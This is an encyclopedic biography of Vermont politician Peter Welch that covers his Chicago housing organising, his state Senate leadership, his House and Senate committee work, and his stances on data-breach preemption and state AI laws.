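# Peter Welch: career in the Vermont Senate, the US House and the US Senate, and his work on technology policy

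## Education, law practice and leadership of the Vermont Senate

Peter Welch (born 1947) is a lawyer and Democratic politician who has been a US senator from Vermont since January 2023. He sat in the Vermont Senate from 1981 to 1989 and again from 2001 to 2007, leading it for part of each period, and held Vermont's only seat in the US House of Representatives from 2007 to 2023. He lost races for Congress and governor between his two periods in the state Senate, and went back to practising law.

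### Holy Cross and Chicago

Welch grew up in Springfield, Massachusetts, and studied history at the College of the Holy Cross, a small Jesuit school in nearby Worcester. He recalled in Roll Call's *Holy Cross Alumni at Home on the Hill* (2011) that he had chosen it as "the path of least resistance". After his second year he went to Chicago for the summer to join a community-organising project that classmates had told him about, then decided to stay for the year. Leaving college would have exposed him to the Vietnam draft, and his parents objected. His father asked Holy Cross to persuade him to return, but staff there instead arranged for him to enrol at Loyola, a Jesuit university in Chicago, so that he could keep organising and remain a student.

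Senator Peter Welch's office has given two accounts of when he went to Chicago. *About Peter* says he left Holy Cross before finishing his degree and hitchhiked to Chicago to fight housing discrimination in 1969. A second biography from his office says he graduated in 1969 and then worked in Chicago as one of the first Robert F. Kennedy Fellows. He went twice, and each account covers only one stay. According to Marcel's 2017 profile for Vermont Business Magazine, *A gentleman in every sense of the word*, Welch spent his junior year in Chicago, returned to Holy Cross for his senior year, and then went back to Chicago on the fellowship, which the Kennedy family had set up for about 30 young organisers. The College of the Holy Cross's *Honorary Degree Citation* (2023) also describes two stays.

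The date in *About Peter* is the mistake. According to a notice from the College of the Holy Cross, Charlie Baker, then a class dean, put the first stay in the academic year 1967–68, when Welch and seven other students worked in the Lawndale area. Welch's memories fit that. He told Marcel that he heard Martin Luther King speak in Atlanta during his first summer with the project, which has to be 1967 at the latest, since King died in April 1968. He was also among the anti-war protesters at the Democratic convention in Chicago in August 1968. In the Bennington Banner's *The importance of path and perspective with Senator Peter Welch* (2024), he said he had "dropped out of college" by then, which slightly overstates it, since he was taking courses at Loyola.

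The organisation Welch worked for became the Contract Buyers League, which targeted the sale of houses to Black families under private contracts instead of mortgages. Banks refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and the Federal Housing Administration would not insure loans there. Speculators bought houses cheaply from frightened white owners and resold them on contract to Black families, often at double the price and at high interest. A buyer who missed one payment after four or five years could lose the house. Jack Macnamara, a Jesuit seminarian, started the League in the dining room of his Lawndale apartment. *An Alley in Chicago*, a biography of the priest Jack Egan, describes how Macnamara and another seminarian copied sale and resale prices from county records until they could see the pattern.

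The League's main tactic was a payment strike. Clyde Ross, who appears in The Chicago Reporter's *Inside the Contract Buyers League's fight against housing discrimination*, had bought his house on contract in 1961 and kept it after joining. When the sheriff came to evict strikers, organisers surrounded the house with people. Once, the police closed off a whole block to evict a family, and the organisers moved the family back in after the police left. Welch did press and contract work during the negotiations that followed, in which Mayor Richard Daley went back and forth between two rooms. Welch told Marcel that the banks agreed to write mortgages, the housing administration agreed to insure them, and sellers began to renegotiate. Welch was a junior member of the campaign, which other people had founded, and the buyers bore its risks. He has said, though, that it sent him to law school because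 he had seen bad laws do the damage and a powerful mayor help to undo some of it.

### Law practice in Vermont

Welch earned his law degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 and moved to Vermont, where he had skied as a boy and where an uncle was town manager of Barre. He worked for nine months at a small practice in White River Junction, clerked for Judge Henry Black of the Vermont Superior Court, and then became a public defender for Windsor and Orange counties.

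He said in Bloomberg Law's *Welch Brings Public Defender View to Senate Judiciary Panel* (2023) that he made that choice because he wanted to help people without access to justice and liked being in a courtroom. Many of his clients had addictions or mental illness, and he came to think that the state relied on criminal courts to deal with problems that had started elsewhere. He also worked on a campaign for Patrick Leahy in the 1970s, nearly half a century before he succeeded him in the US Senate.

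Welch then helped found Welch, Graham & Manby, a personal-injury firm in White River Junction, and remained a partner for about 30 years. According to his HuffPost author biography, he did unpaid work for women whose insurers had refused to cover cancer treatment and for employees who had lost their health benefits. His Senate office also cites high-profile wins that restored workers' retirement benefits and protected elderly people's property rights. Both accounts come from Welch's side and omit the clients, courts and years, so they indicate the kind of law he practised but are little help in judging how much any case mattered.

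### What the president pro tempore does

The Vermont Senate has 30 members, who serve two-year terms. Its presiding officer is the lieutenant governor, a member of the executive branch elected statewide. The senators elect one of their own as president pro tempore to lead the chamber. VTDigger's *Who's in charge of the Vermont Legislature* (2024) explains that the lieutenant governor chairs the sittings, rules on procedure and breaks ties, but takes no part in debate. The president pro tempore debates and votes like any other senator, stands in when the lieutenant governor is away, and in practice decides which bills reach the floor and when, unless a majority objects.

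That last power comes from one sentence in the Vermont Senate's permanent rules (2023), under which senators take up bills out of their normal order at the president pro tempore's request. Senators adopted the version on which these rules are based in March 1989, two months after Welch's first term as leader ended, so the wording is a better guide to his second term than to his first.

The post of president pro tempore is weaker than it looks because its holder shares the power to appoint committees, where senators do most of the work on a bill. VSARA's *General Assembly, 1778*, a history from the state archives, traces the reason to 1836, the Senate's first year, when Lieutenant Governor David Camp told senators that it would be improper to let the presiding officer fill their committees, since they had no say in who held that position. Senators tried several methods over the next 70 years.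 In 1906 they settled on the Committee on Committees, a panel made up of the lieutenant governor, the president pro tempore and a third senator elected by the chamber. This panel, which was in place for both of Welch's terms, appoints the members and chairs of every standing committee. The full Senate can overturn a choice if a senator moves to do so by the next legislative day.

The president pro tempore has one of three votes on the panel that picks the Senate's committee chairs and members. The speaker of the Vermont House picks all of that chamber's committee chairs and members alone. The other two people on the Senate panel need not be allies of the president pro tempore. After the 2024 elections, Valley News reported, Republican lieutenant governor John Rodgers sat on the panel with Phil Baruth, the Democratic and Progressive president pro tempore. Chairs decide which bills get a hearing,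 and they can defy a leader with less fear because no single leader can remove them. The chairs of Appropriations, which handles spending, and Finance, which handles taxes, may be as influential as the president pro tempore, according to VTDigger.

Welch first served as minority leader, a post with even less power. The party with the second-largest number of seats chooses one of its members to set its priorities and keep the party united. The minority leader has no automatic place on the Committee on Committees and does not control the calendar.

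### First term as leader, and two defeats

Welch won a Vermont Senate seat in Windsor County in 1980, the year Ronald Reagan was first elected president. According to HuffPost, he was only the second Democrat to win a Senate seat there. Democrats made him minority leader in January 1983, at the start of his second term. They won control of the chamber at the next election, and in January 1985 senators elected him president pro tempore, unanimously according to his office. Whigs and then Republicans had dominated Vermont politics since the 1830s, and Welch was the first Democrat to hold the post.

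Political changes during those four years affected what Welch could do. Madeleine Kunin, a Democrat, was governor throughout, according to Polidata's *Election Membership Grid*, which lists the winners of each statewide race. The lieutenant governor was Peter Smith, a Republican, until January 1987, and then Howard Dean, a Democrat. Welch therefore shared the Committee on Committees with a Republican for his first two years and with a fellow Democrat for the next two. The 1986 elections and one legislator's later change of party also gave Democrats a numerical majority in both chambers for the first time.

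The housing and conservation trust fund dates from 1987, in the middle of this favourable period. It put state money into building affordable homes and keeping farms and forests free of development, two causes that often compete for the same land. The HuffPost biography credits Welch with a "major role" in setting it up, and lists hundreds of homes and thousands of acres among the results. The biography mostly calls him Peter and reads as if it came from his own office, so its account is best treated as his claim.

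Welch plausibly helped the fund become law, since a Senate leader who controls the calendar can make sure that a bill gets its vote and can help put sympathetic senators on the committees that handle it. But a bill that spends state money also has to get through the Appropriations Committee, the House and the governor. Governor Kunin, House Speaker Ralph Wright and the committee chairs all had the power to stop the fund, and because Democrats were in charge at every stage, it is hard to identify anything that happened only because Welch was leader. He led the chamber that passed the law, but it remains unproven whether he conceived it, wrote any of it or rescued it at a difficult moment.

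Welch gave up his state Senate seat in 1988 to run for Vermont's US House seat. He lost a four-way Democratic primary to Paul Poirier by 54 votes, according to Marcel's profile. Peter Smith, a Republican who had served with Welch on the Committee on Committees, won the general election in November. Bernie Sanders, an independent, finished second and Poirier third.

Two years later Welch was the Democratic nominee for governor and lost to Richard Snelling, a Republican who had been governor while Welch was minority leader. The office passed from the Democrats to the Republicans, then back to the Democrats in 1991, when Snelling died and Dean, still lieutenant governor, succeeded him. Welch returned to his firm and, as he put it, was out of politics "pretty much for the 90s".

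### Second term as leader

In 2001, Cheryl Rivers, a Windsor County senator, left to take a full-time job, and Dean appointed Welch to the rest of her term. Welch returned to the Senate that December and won election to the seat in 2002. His colleagues again chose him as president pro tempore in January 2003, when he had been back for barely a year. Welch told Marcel they chose him because he had "been gone so long people forgot why they were mad at me". His four earlier years in the job presumably helped too.

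This time he faced a Republican governor, Jim Douglas, who took office the same month. Some Democratic senators wanted to make life hard for Douglas, hoping to win back the governorship. Welch says he reminded them that "the same people who had voted for us voted for him".

The 2006 health care law is a better test of Welch's leadership than the trust fund, because Democrats could not count on the governor to sign it. The law created Catamount Health, a programme of subsidised insurance for uninsured Vermonters. Either Governor Jim Douglas, a Republican, had to accept the bill or two-thirds of each chamber had to override his veto. Some of the credit for the final law therefore belongs to Douglas, and some to the House and to the Senate committees on health, taxes and spending.

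The evidence for Welch's role comes from Thomas Huebner, president of the hospital in Rutland, who told Marcel that Welch "was active in helping to establish Catamount Health". Huebner had worked in the field and was speaking from outside Welch's office, so his account is stronger evidence than the line about the trust fund. But he was hardly neutral, since hospitals gain when more of their patients have insurance, and in the same interview he praised Welch for defending a federal drug-discount programme on which his hospital relied. "Active in helping" is also a modest phrase that could describe either a leader who brokered the deal with Douglas or one who backed the bill and scheduled time for it.

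Welch's remark about Douglas's voters slightly supports the first reading, since it shows a leader inclined to bargain. But he was describing his general approach more than a decade later, and he did not connect it to this bill. He left the Senate in January 2007 for the US House, having won the seat Sanders was giving up.

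## Election to the US House and Senate, and committee work in each

In 2006, Welch won Vermont's at-large House seat, which represents the whole state. The Constitution gives every state at least one representative and divides the rest by population. Vermont, with about 643,000 people at the 2020 census, gets only one. It used to have more, and the Vermont Election Archive's *A brief history of electoral competition for U.S. House in Vermont* lists contests in two districts until 1930 and a single statewide contest from 1932.

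A state's only representative answers to the same voters as its two senators, and no state legislature can redraw the district to help or hurt the incumbent. But the state has only one person's committee seats in the House. Texas, with 38 representatives, is likely to have a member on almost any committee that matters to it, while Vermont had no House member on the Agriculture Committee when Welch was not on it. If no presidential candidate wins a majority of electors, the House chooses the president with one vote per state, as it last did in 1825, and Vermont's member casts the state's vote alone.

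### The 2006 race and seven re-elections

Sanders ran for the US Senate in 2006, leaving his House seat open. Welch ran for it against the Republican Martha Rainville, who had commanded the Vermont National Guard. Republicans saw her as one of their best chances to offset losses elsewhere, according to *U.S. House hopefuls square off at Midd* (Schlickeisen, 2006), an account of a September debate at Middlebury College. Welch led by only about six points in the polls at the time.

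Both candidates renounced negative advertising. Rainville promoted her promise in her first television spot, pledging to run no advertisements that tore down her opponent and to use "no guilt by association". A columnist quoted in Seven Days' *Rainville Reveals Battle Plan* (2006) thought the pledge was part of her campaign strategy. Association with her party was her main weakness, since she was running in a Democratic-leaning state while Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. When asked whom she would support for speaker of the House, a question the column said she disliked, she answered, "I don't know. Would I abstain?"

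Welch raised the subject again at a climate rally a month before the election, arguing that electing Rainville would support Republican leaders who opposed significant limits on greenhouse gases (Schlickeisen, *Climate change issues heat up Vt. House race*, 2006). The argument linked Rainville to her party's leaders, but it was fair, because a new member's first vote is for speaker and the majority party then controls which bills reach the floor.

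The promise about advertisements seems to have held. The Middlebury Campus, in *Both parties claim victories in Vermont National Democrats win House majority* (2006), cited studies by CNN and other national outlets suggesting that this may have been the only House race in the country without a negative advertisement. Welch won 53% to 45% (139,815 votes to 117,023), and six minor candidates shared most of the rest. He was the first Democrat to represent Vermont in the House since 1961. Sanders, an independent, had already caucused with the Democrats, so Welch's victory did not add to their numbers, but the party still won the majority that year.

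Welch won re-election to the House seven times, each time with at least 64% of the vote. Vermont Election Archive's *General Election Results* gives his share for the years to 2016, and the state's returns give 69% for 2018 and 67% for 2020. His weakest results came in 2010 and 2014, which were good years for Republicans nationally. In 2008 no Republican was on the party's primary ballot, and enough Republican voters wrote in Welch's name to give him the nomination. He is therefore listed as "Democratic / Republican" in the official record, Vermont Election Archive's *2008 Nov 4 General Election*, and he won that election with 83% of the vote.

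Welch was again both parties' nominee in 2016, when he took almost 90% of the vote. He won the Republican nomination with a write-in share of only about 4.5%, because no one else had more. The double nominations are better evidence of how weak the Vermont Republican Party had become in federal races than of Republican enthusiasm for Welch.

### Committees in the House

A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may hold hearings and consider bills. When a member introduces a bill, the House sends it to the committee or committees with jurisdiction, and most bills go no further. Any member can sponsor a bill on any subject, but only the committee's members can question witnesses, offer amendments in committee and vote on whether to send the bill to the full House.

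Welch's committees changed with his seniority and with his party's fortunes. A numbered Congress lasts two years, and he served in eight of them.

| Congress | Years | House majority | Welch's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110th | 2007–2009 | Democratic | Rules; Oversight and Government Reform |
| 111th | 2009–2011 | Democratic | Energy and Commerce; Oversight and Government Reform; Standards of Official Conduct |
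| 112th | 2011–2013 | Republican | Agriculture; Oversight and Government Reform |
| 113th–115th | 2013–2019 | Republican | Energy and Commerce; Oversight and Government Reform |
| 116th–117th | 2019–2023 | Democratic | Energy and Commerce; Oversight and Government Reform; Intelligence |

The Rules Committee sets the terms on which the House debates each bill, including which amendments members may offer. Party leaders control the committee closely, so it was an unusual assignment for a newcomer, though Welch had spent years controlling the Vermont Senate's calendar. The Oversight Committee investigates federal agencies and spending, and the Committee on Standards of Official Conduct, now called the Ethics Committee, investigates House members.

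Energy and Commerce was his most valuable committee assignment. The committee covers energy, public health, much of health insurance, telecommunications and consumer protection. Welch joined in 2009, when it was working on the Affordable Care Act and a bill to limit greenhouse gases, the cause he had campaigned on. The health bill became law in 2010. The climate bill passed the House, but the Senate never voted on it.

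Democrats lost the House in the 2010 elections, and with it many of their committee seats. Welch was among the junior members who had to leave Energy and Commerce. He spent the 112th Congress on Agriculture, which suited a dairy state, and became one of several chief deputy whips, who help party leaders count and gather votes. He returned to Energy and Commerce in 2013 and stayed until he left the House. He took part in the 2015 debate over data security because the committee had jurisdiction over consumer protection. WAMC, a public radio network in the north-east, also listed Intelligence among his final House committees. That committee oversees the spy agencies, and its hearings led to Donald Trump's first impeachment.

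In his first House term, Welch refused to support the impeachment of George W. Bush and Dick Cheney that anti-war Vermonters wanted, and some of them protested at his offices. He said that ending the Iraq War came first and that impeachment would distract Congress from it. In December 2019, he voted for both articles of impeachment against Donald Trump.

### Working with Republicans

Welch was in the minority for eight of his 16 years in the House. Minority members have very little power to force a vote, so he often needed a Republican partner to get anything passed. He also sought Republican partners when Democrats held the majority.

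In his first term, Welch joined Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, in a campaign to make wealthy universities spend more of their endowments, possibly on lowering tuition. Private charitable foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but universities have no such minimum. Several of the richest universities expanded financial aid around that time, though Grassley had been pressing them before Welch joined, and they had their own reasons to compete for students. Congress did not set a minimum payout for universities.

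Welch later worked with the House Republican leader Eric Cantor on a bill that became law, the Gabriella Miller Kids First Research Act, named after a girl who had died of a brain tumour. It ended public funding for the parties' presidential conventions and authorised $126 million over ten years for research on childhood diseases at the National Institutes of Health. Barack Obama signed it in April 2014. The authorisation only permitted the spending, and Congress provided the money in later spending bills.

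Many House Democrats voted against the bill, objecting that Republicans were taking credit for about $12.6 million a year after automatic budget cuts had taken roughly $1.5 billion from the same institutes in 2013. They were right that the cuts were much larger than the new funding. Welch's vote can be defended on the grounds that voting no would not have restored the $1.5 billion, and the research programme exists. He made a similar bargain on a smaller matter when he worked with Paul Ryan, a Wisconsin Republican. Both their states make a lot of cheese, and they opposed federal rules that threatened the ageing of cheese on wooden shelves. The Food and Drug Administration backed away from the idea in 2014.

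These were good subjects for cooperation because neither party had to give up anything central to its programme. Cooperation on them is weak evidence of whether Welch could have found Republican votes for the climate limits he wanted, and he had no comparable success with those limits.

### The succession to Patrick Leahy

Patrick Leahy announced on 15 November 2021 that he would retire after 48 years in the Senate. Welch entered the race a week later, and Sanders endorsed him at once. Several other Democrats had considered running, but few wanted to face a popular congressman who had Sanders's support. Becca Balint, then president pro tempore of the Vermont Senate, ran for Welch's House seat instead and won it, moving from the state senate to the US House as he had in 2006.

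Holding an at-large House seat helped Welch when he ran for the Senate, because he had already won eight elections with the same statewide electorate. A representative from a large state usually has to introduce himself to millions of new voters. In the Democratic primary on 9 August 2022, Welch won 87% of the vote, against 7% for Isaac Evans-Frantz, an activist, and 5% for Niki Thran, a doctor.

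The Republican primary was closer and probably had more effect on the size of his eventual win. Christina Nolan, a former US attorney, had the support of Governor Phil Scott and of Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate Republicans. She lost 42% to 38% to Gerald Malloy, an army veteran well to her right. Nolan probably would not have beaten Welch either, since a poll in April had put him 35 points ahead of her.

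Welch won the general election in November by 68.47% to 28.03%, or 196,575 votes to 80,468, and carried every county but one. He became the second Democrat to win a Senate election in Vermont, after Leahy. At 75, he was the oldest person to win a first term in the Senate.

### Committees in the Senate

Welch's early Senate committee assignments were also partly due to Leahy. Welch received seats on Agriculture, Commerce, Judiciary and Rules for the 118th Congress (2023–2025). VTDigger noted that Leahy had chaired both Agriculture and Judiciary at different times. Welch did not inherit Leahy's seniority, so he joined as a junior member.

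The Senate Agriculture Committee writes the farm bill, a large package of farm and food programmes that Congress is supposed to renew about every five years. The Senate Rules Committee, unlike the House committee of the same name, deals with federal elections and the Senate's own administration. The Senate Commerce Committee covers transport, communications, science and consumer protection, and its work was the closest to that of Welch's old House committee, Energy and Commerce.

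The Senate Judiciary Committee was an obvious choice for Welch, a former public defender. It holds hearings on the president's nominees to the federal courts, including the Supreme Court, and votes on whether to send them to the full Senate. It also handles criminal law, civil liberties, immigration, competition law and copyright.

On the Commerce Committee, Welch soon led another successful bill with a Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas. The TRANQ Research Act, which Joe Biden signed in December 2023, directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory, to study xylazine and other new drugs and how to detect them. Xylazine, known as "tranq", is an animal sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl. It is dangerous partly because the usual antidote to an opioid overdose does not reverse its effects. The law covers only research and testing, not treatment or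 punishment, which helps explain how Welch and Cruz could agree on it.

When the 119th Congress began in January 2025, Welch gave up his seats on Commerce and the Joint Economic Committee and joined Finance. He stayed on Agriculture, Judiciary and Rules. Finance has jurisdiction over taxes, tariffs, Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, and senators of both parties compete for seats on it. In *Senator Welch to Join Finance Committee in 119th Congress* (2025), from his office, Welch said he would use the seat to lower costs and oppose Trump's tariffs and tax cuts for the wealthy.

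The exchange weakened his position on technology policy because he left the committee responsible for the Digital Platform Commission Act, though he stayed on the one that handles copyright and therefore the TRAIN Act. In principle, Finance offered him more influence over health costs and taxes, two of his longtime concerns. But Republicans held the majority, and they passed their main tax and spending law in July 2025 without a single Democratic vote.

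Welch also became a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee or subcommittee, in two places. Senator Peter Welch's office, in *Welch to Serve as Ranking Member of Rural Development and Energy Subcommittee*, set out what each subcommittee covers. The Agriculture subcommittee oversees federal rural development programmes, including loans, utilities, broadband and renewable energy. The Judiciary Subcommittee on the Constitution has a wider remit:

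- proposed constitutional amendments, the separation of powers, and the enforcement of constitutional rights;
- civil rights and civil liberties laws, with oversight of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division;
- relations between the federal government and the states, and agreements among states.

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, chaired the Constitution subcommittee, and Welch was its ranking member. A ranking member leads the minority's questioning and negotiates with the chair, but cannot schedule a hearing alone. Welch promised to use his post to resist overreach by the Trump administration, though he was mostly limited to argument and publicity.

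### Positions and laws since 2023

Welch has usually voted with his party in the Senate, but he has differed from most of his colleagues over the war in Gaza. On 26 November 2023, seven weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, he called for an indefinite ceasefire. He was the third senator to call for a ceasefire, and did so before Sanders. Two months later he voted for a Sanders resolution that would have applied human rights conditions to military aid for Israel, which failed by 72 votes to 11. In April 2025 he supported another Sanders attempt, this time to block $8.8 billion in arms sales to Israel, which failed by 82 to 15.

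On 10 July 2024 Welch became the first Democratic senator to call publicly for Biden to withdraw from the presidential election, writing in The Washington Post that he should do so for the "good of the country". Biden withdrew 11 days later. Welch's article made it easier for other senators to speak, but it was probably only a small factor in Biden's decision, since Biden also faced poor polls, worried donors and pressure from Democrats much more powerful than a first-term senator.

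Welch and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, led the Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act in the Senate. The act lets schools in the national lunch programme serve whole and 2% milk again. Since 2012, federal rules had allowed them to serve only skimmed or low-fat milk. The act also excludes milk fat from the limit on saturated fat in school meals. Supporters argued that children throw away milk they do not like and so miss its nutrients. Opponents worried about saturated fat, which most dietary guidance had told people to limit. An earlier version passed the House in 2023 but did not pass the Senate. Trump signed the new one in January 2026.

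The law combined much of what Welch had been doing since 2007. It concerned dairy farming, it fell under the jurisdiction of a committee he sat on, and he had a Republican partner on it. More Americans will probably encounter this law, at lunch, than anything else in his Senate record.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. According to Robinson's *Vermont’s Sen. Bernie Sanders poised to get back powerful committee chair* (2026), Vermont's three members could all expect more power as a result, and Sanders hoped to chair the Senate's health committee again. Welch was not up for election because his term runs until January 2029.

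On 1 December Senate Democrats chose between Chuck Schumer, their leader since 2017, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, a progressive challenger. Welch had been undecided two weeks earlier. He and Sanders voted for Van Hollen, but Schumer won by 38 to 12, as Robinson reported in *Vermont’s U.S. senators back Chris Van Hollen’s losing bid for Senate leader* (2026). Two days later Schumer named the rest of the leadership for a majority of 56 seats. The list in the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) includes Sanders but not Welch.

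That announcement did not cover committee seats, so Welch's assignments from the 119th Congress still stood in early December 2026. If he keeps his two subcommittee posts when the 120th Congress opens in January 2027, he would normally become chair of both and could call hearings on subjects where he has so far needed a Republican's agreement. Backing Van Hollen would not necessarily prevent this, because seniority usually matters more than loyalty in filling such posts.

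## Data privacy, and whether federal law should override state law

Welch first took up technology policy as a matter of rural internet access. Companies earn little from running fast internet lines to scattered houses, so much of Vermont depended on subsidies. His seat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee gave him a role in overseeing the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and cable companies and runs several of those subsidies.

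In the House, Welch promoted the E-Rate Support for School Bus Wi-Fi Act. E-Rate is an FCC programme that helps schools and libraries pay for internet access, and the bill would have let schools use it to put Wi-Fi on buses so that children with long rides could do their homework. Congress did not pass it. The FCC opened E-Rate to school buses in 2023 without a new law, which made the change easier to reverse, and Republicans later voted to end the support. In a statement from his Senate office, Welch called this an "unnecessary Republican rollback".

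A much larger sum came from BEAD, a grant programme for places without fast internet that Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law. Vermont's share was nearly $230 million, according to Welch's office. The Trump administration later used the programme to pressure states that had passed AI laws.

### The privacy working group

In August 2013 an Energy and Commerce subcommittee set up a working group on online privacy, led by Welch and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed the other members as the Republicans Joe Barton, Pete Olson and Mike Pompeo and the Democrats Jan Schakowsky, Bobby Rush and Jerry McNerney. Blackburn said the group would seek bipartisan agreement on protecting people's sensitive information while encouraging American innovation.

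The group met representatives of the data-collection industry in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and five other consumer and privacy organisations objected in EPIC's *Letter to Privacy Task Force* (2013). They asked Blackburn and Welch to open the meetings and keep a public record, and quoted House rules that require committees to admit the public and reporters. Those rules cover committees and subcommittees, but arguably not an informal working group, so the organisations' general case for openness was stronger than their appeal to the rules.

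The group's work became the basis of a bill. At a hearing recorded in the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade's *Discussion Draft of H.R. ____, the Data Security and Breach Notification Act* (2015), Welch said there had been "good input from all of the affected parties", including consumer groups. Because there was no public record of the group's work, outsiders could not check how much difference that input had made.

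### The 2015 data security bill

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but Congress can choose how much state law to displace. It can set a floor, which removes weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in force, or a ceiling, which removes both. Blackburn and Welch proposed a ceiling in the Data Security and Breach Notification Act, which they released in draft in March 2015 and introduced on 14 April.

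The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015* (2017) gives the text the committee approved. It required companies and non-profit organisations to take "reasonable" measures to secure personal information, judged by their size and the nature of their work. After a breach, they had to repair the system and investigate. They also had to tell the people affected within 30 days, unless they found no reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other economic harm. The 30 days began only after a company had restored its system and worked out the effects of the breach. Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, warned at the hearing that this could take months.

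In exchange, the bill displaced state law on both subjects. Forty-seven states, including Vermont, required companies to tell customers about breaches, and 12 had laws on data security. The bill let state attorneys general sue under the new federal standard but barred them from enforcing their own states' statutes against the companies it covered.

The bill would also have overridden some federal rules. The FCC required telephone, cable and satellite companies to protect customer records and report breaches, whether or not anyone stood to lose money. The bill would have cancelled the data security and breach parts of those requirements and made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency, responsible instead. The FCC could write detailed rules in advance, while the FTC would mostly act after something had gone wrong. Laura Moy, a lawyer at the Open Technology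 Institute, argued that the bill would have stopped the FCC from fining AT&T $25 million over an internal privacy breach, according to IAPP's *National breach standard takes a step forward*.

Welch tried to settle the worry about the FCC when the subcommittee amended the draft. In the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade's *Markup on H.R. ____, the Data Breach Security and Notification Act* (2015), he asked the committee's lawyer whether the bill would override state privacy laws or the FCC's power over privacy, including its ban on cable companies disclosing what subscribers watch, and the lawyer said no each time. Schakowsky replied that Moy and an FCC official had testified otherwise.

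The lawyer's answer is correct only for deliberate disclosure. A cable company still could not sell a subscriber's viewing history. But if hackers copied that history, the FCC's security rules would no longer apply, and the bill's own duties would not cover the breach because its list of personal information did not include viewing history.

### A breach the bill would have missed

That list left larger gaps in the protection of health data. Schakowsky said at the hearing that Texas and Florida protected health information that the federal medical privacy law did not cover, such as records of over-the-counter drug purchases, and that the draft did not protect it.

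Suppose an online shop with no pharmacy sells emergency contraceptive pills to a woman in Texas. Thieves copy her name, home address and order history, but no card number or password. Under Texas law as Schakowsky described it, the order history is protected health information, so the shop has to tell her about the theft.

Under the bill, order histories would not have counted as "personal information", and a name and home address would have counted only when combined with a full date of birth and a mother's maiden name. The shop would therefore not have had to notify her of the theft or consider whether she might suffer harm, and the Texas notification law would no longer have applied. The FTC could still have used its general power against unfair business practices, and she could still have sued under common law, but she would first have had to find out about the theft.

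### The committee vote

The full committee approved the bill on 15 April by 29 votes to 20, along party lines. Welch, who had helped introduce it the day before, voted against it but said afterwards, "I think we can fix it."

He probably objected to the bill's details rather than to preemption, which he defended at the same meeting. Republicans had just cut the fine for each failure to notify a customer from $11,000 to $1,000, capped the FTC's total fines for first offences, and narrowed the definition of personal information. The House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade's *Roll Call Vote # 1* (2015) shows that Welch had voted with the other Democrats for an amendment to let the FTC widen the definition as criminals changed their methods. The amendment failed by 12 votes to 7. He backed another unsuccessful amendment in the full committee, according to Inside Privacy's *House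 Committees Approve Information Sharing and Data Breach Notice Bills*.

Next TV's *Still-Divided Committee Passes Data Breach Bill* reports Welch saying that he was not ordinarily a fan of federal preemption, but that the internet went everywhere while strong state protections stopped at the "four corners" of the state. This is a good argument for a national law, since people in states with weak rules had little protection, but it is a weak reason to override stronger state laws. State breach laws generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is, so a Californian did not lose California's protection by shopping with a firm in Ohio. States were also closing the gap without Congress, and by 2018 all 50 had breach notification laws.

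A national minimum standard would have met his concern about states with weak laws. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed one that used California's security standards and let states go further. The committee rejected it in what Democrats who dissented from the committee's report described as a party-line vote, which suggests that Welch supported it. His reason for accepting a federal standard that states could not exceed was more likely political, since Republicans held the majority and wanted a single standard for business. Welch said he kept health information out of the bill partly to get enough votes to pass it.

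The dissenters, led by the committee's ranking member, Frank Pallone, agreed that the country needed a federal law. They objected that 38 of the state and territorial laws required notice in more circumstances than the bill did, and that attorneys general would not hear about breaches. EPIC's *House Reconsiders Data Breach Bill* criticised the loss of stronger state laws and of the FCC's authority. EPIC had earlier urged Congress to set a baseline and let states experiment. Massachusetts had one of the stronger laws, and its attorney general, Maura Healey, said the bill would "scale back our state's essential safeguards against cybercrime", according to IAPP's *Breach notification bill inches forward*.

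The bill would have created a data security duty in the 38 states that had none and let the FTC fine companies in more cases. Michael Burgess, the Texas Republican who chaired the subcommittee, argued that hackers wanted data they could turn into money, so a narrow bill would deal with the biggest threat. But the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected the change to be small because most companies already met similar state requirements. It expected the FTC to hire two more people. Residents of states with strong laws would have lost some protections and gained little in return.

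The committee did not file its report until 3 January 2017, the last day of that Congress, and the bill expired without a House vote.

### State laws on AI

In 2025, a decade after the data security bill, Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in their budget bill. Under the Senate version, a state that enforced its own rules would have lost access to a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025. Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* names Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator to vote against removal, so Welch voted for it, though such a lopsided vote is weak evidence of any one senator's convictions.

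Blackburn, by then a senator, was a lead sponsor of the amendment, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). She had earlier negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz but abandoned it. Welch and Blackburn, who had led the 2015 effort to replace state data laws, both voted to protect state AI laws.

Donald Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws the part of their BEAD money not needed for building networks.

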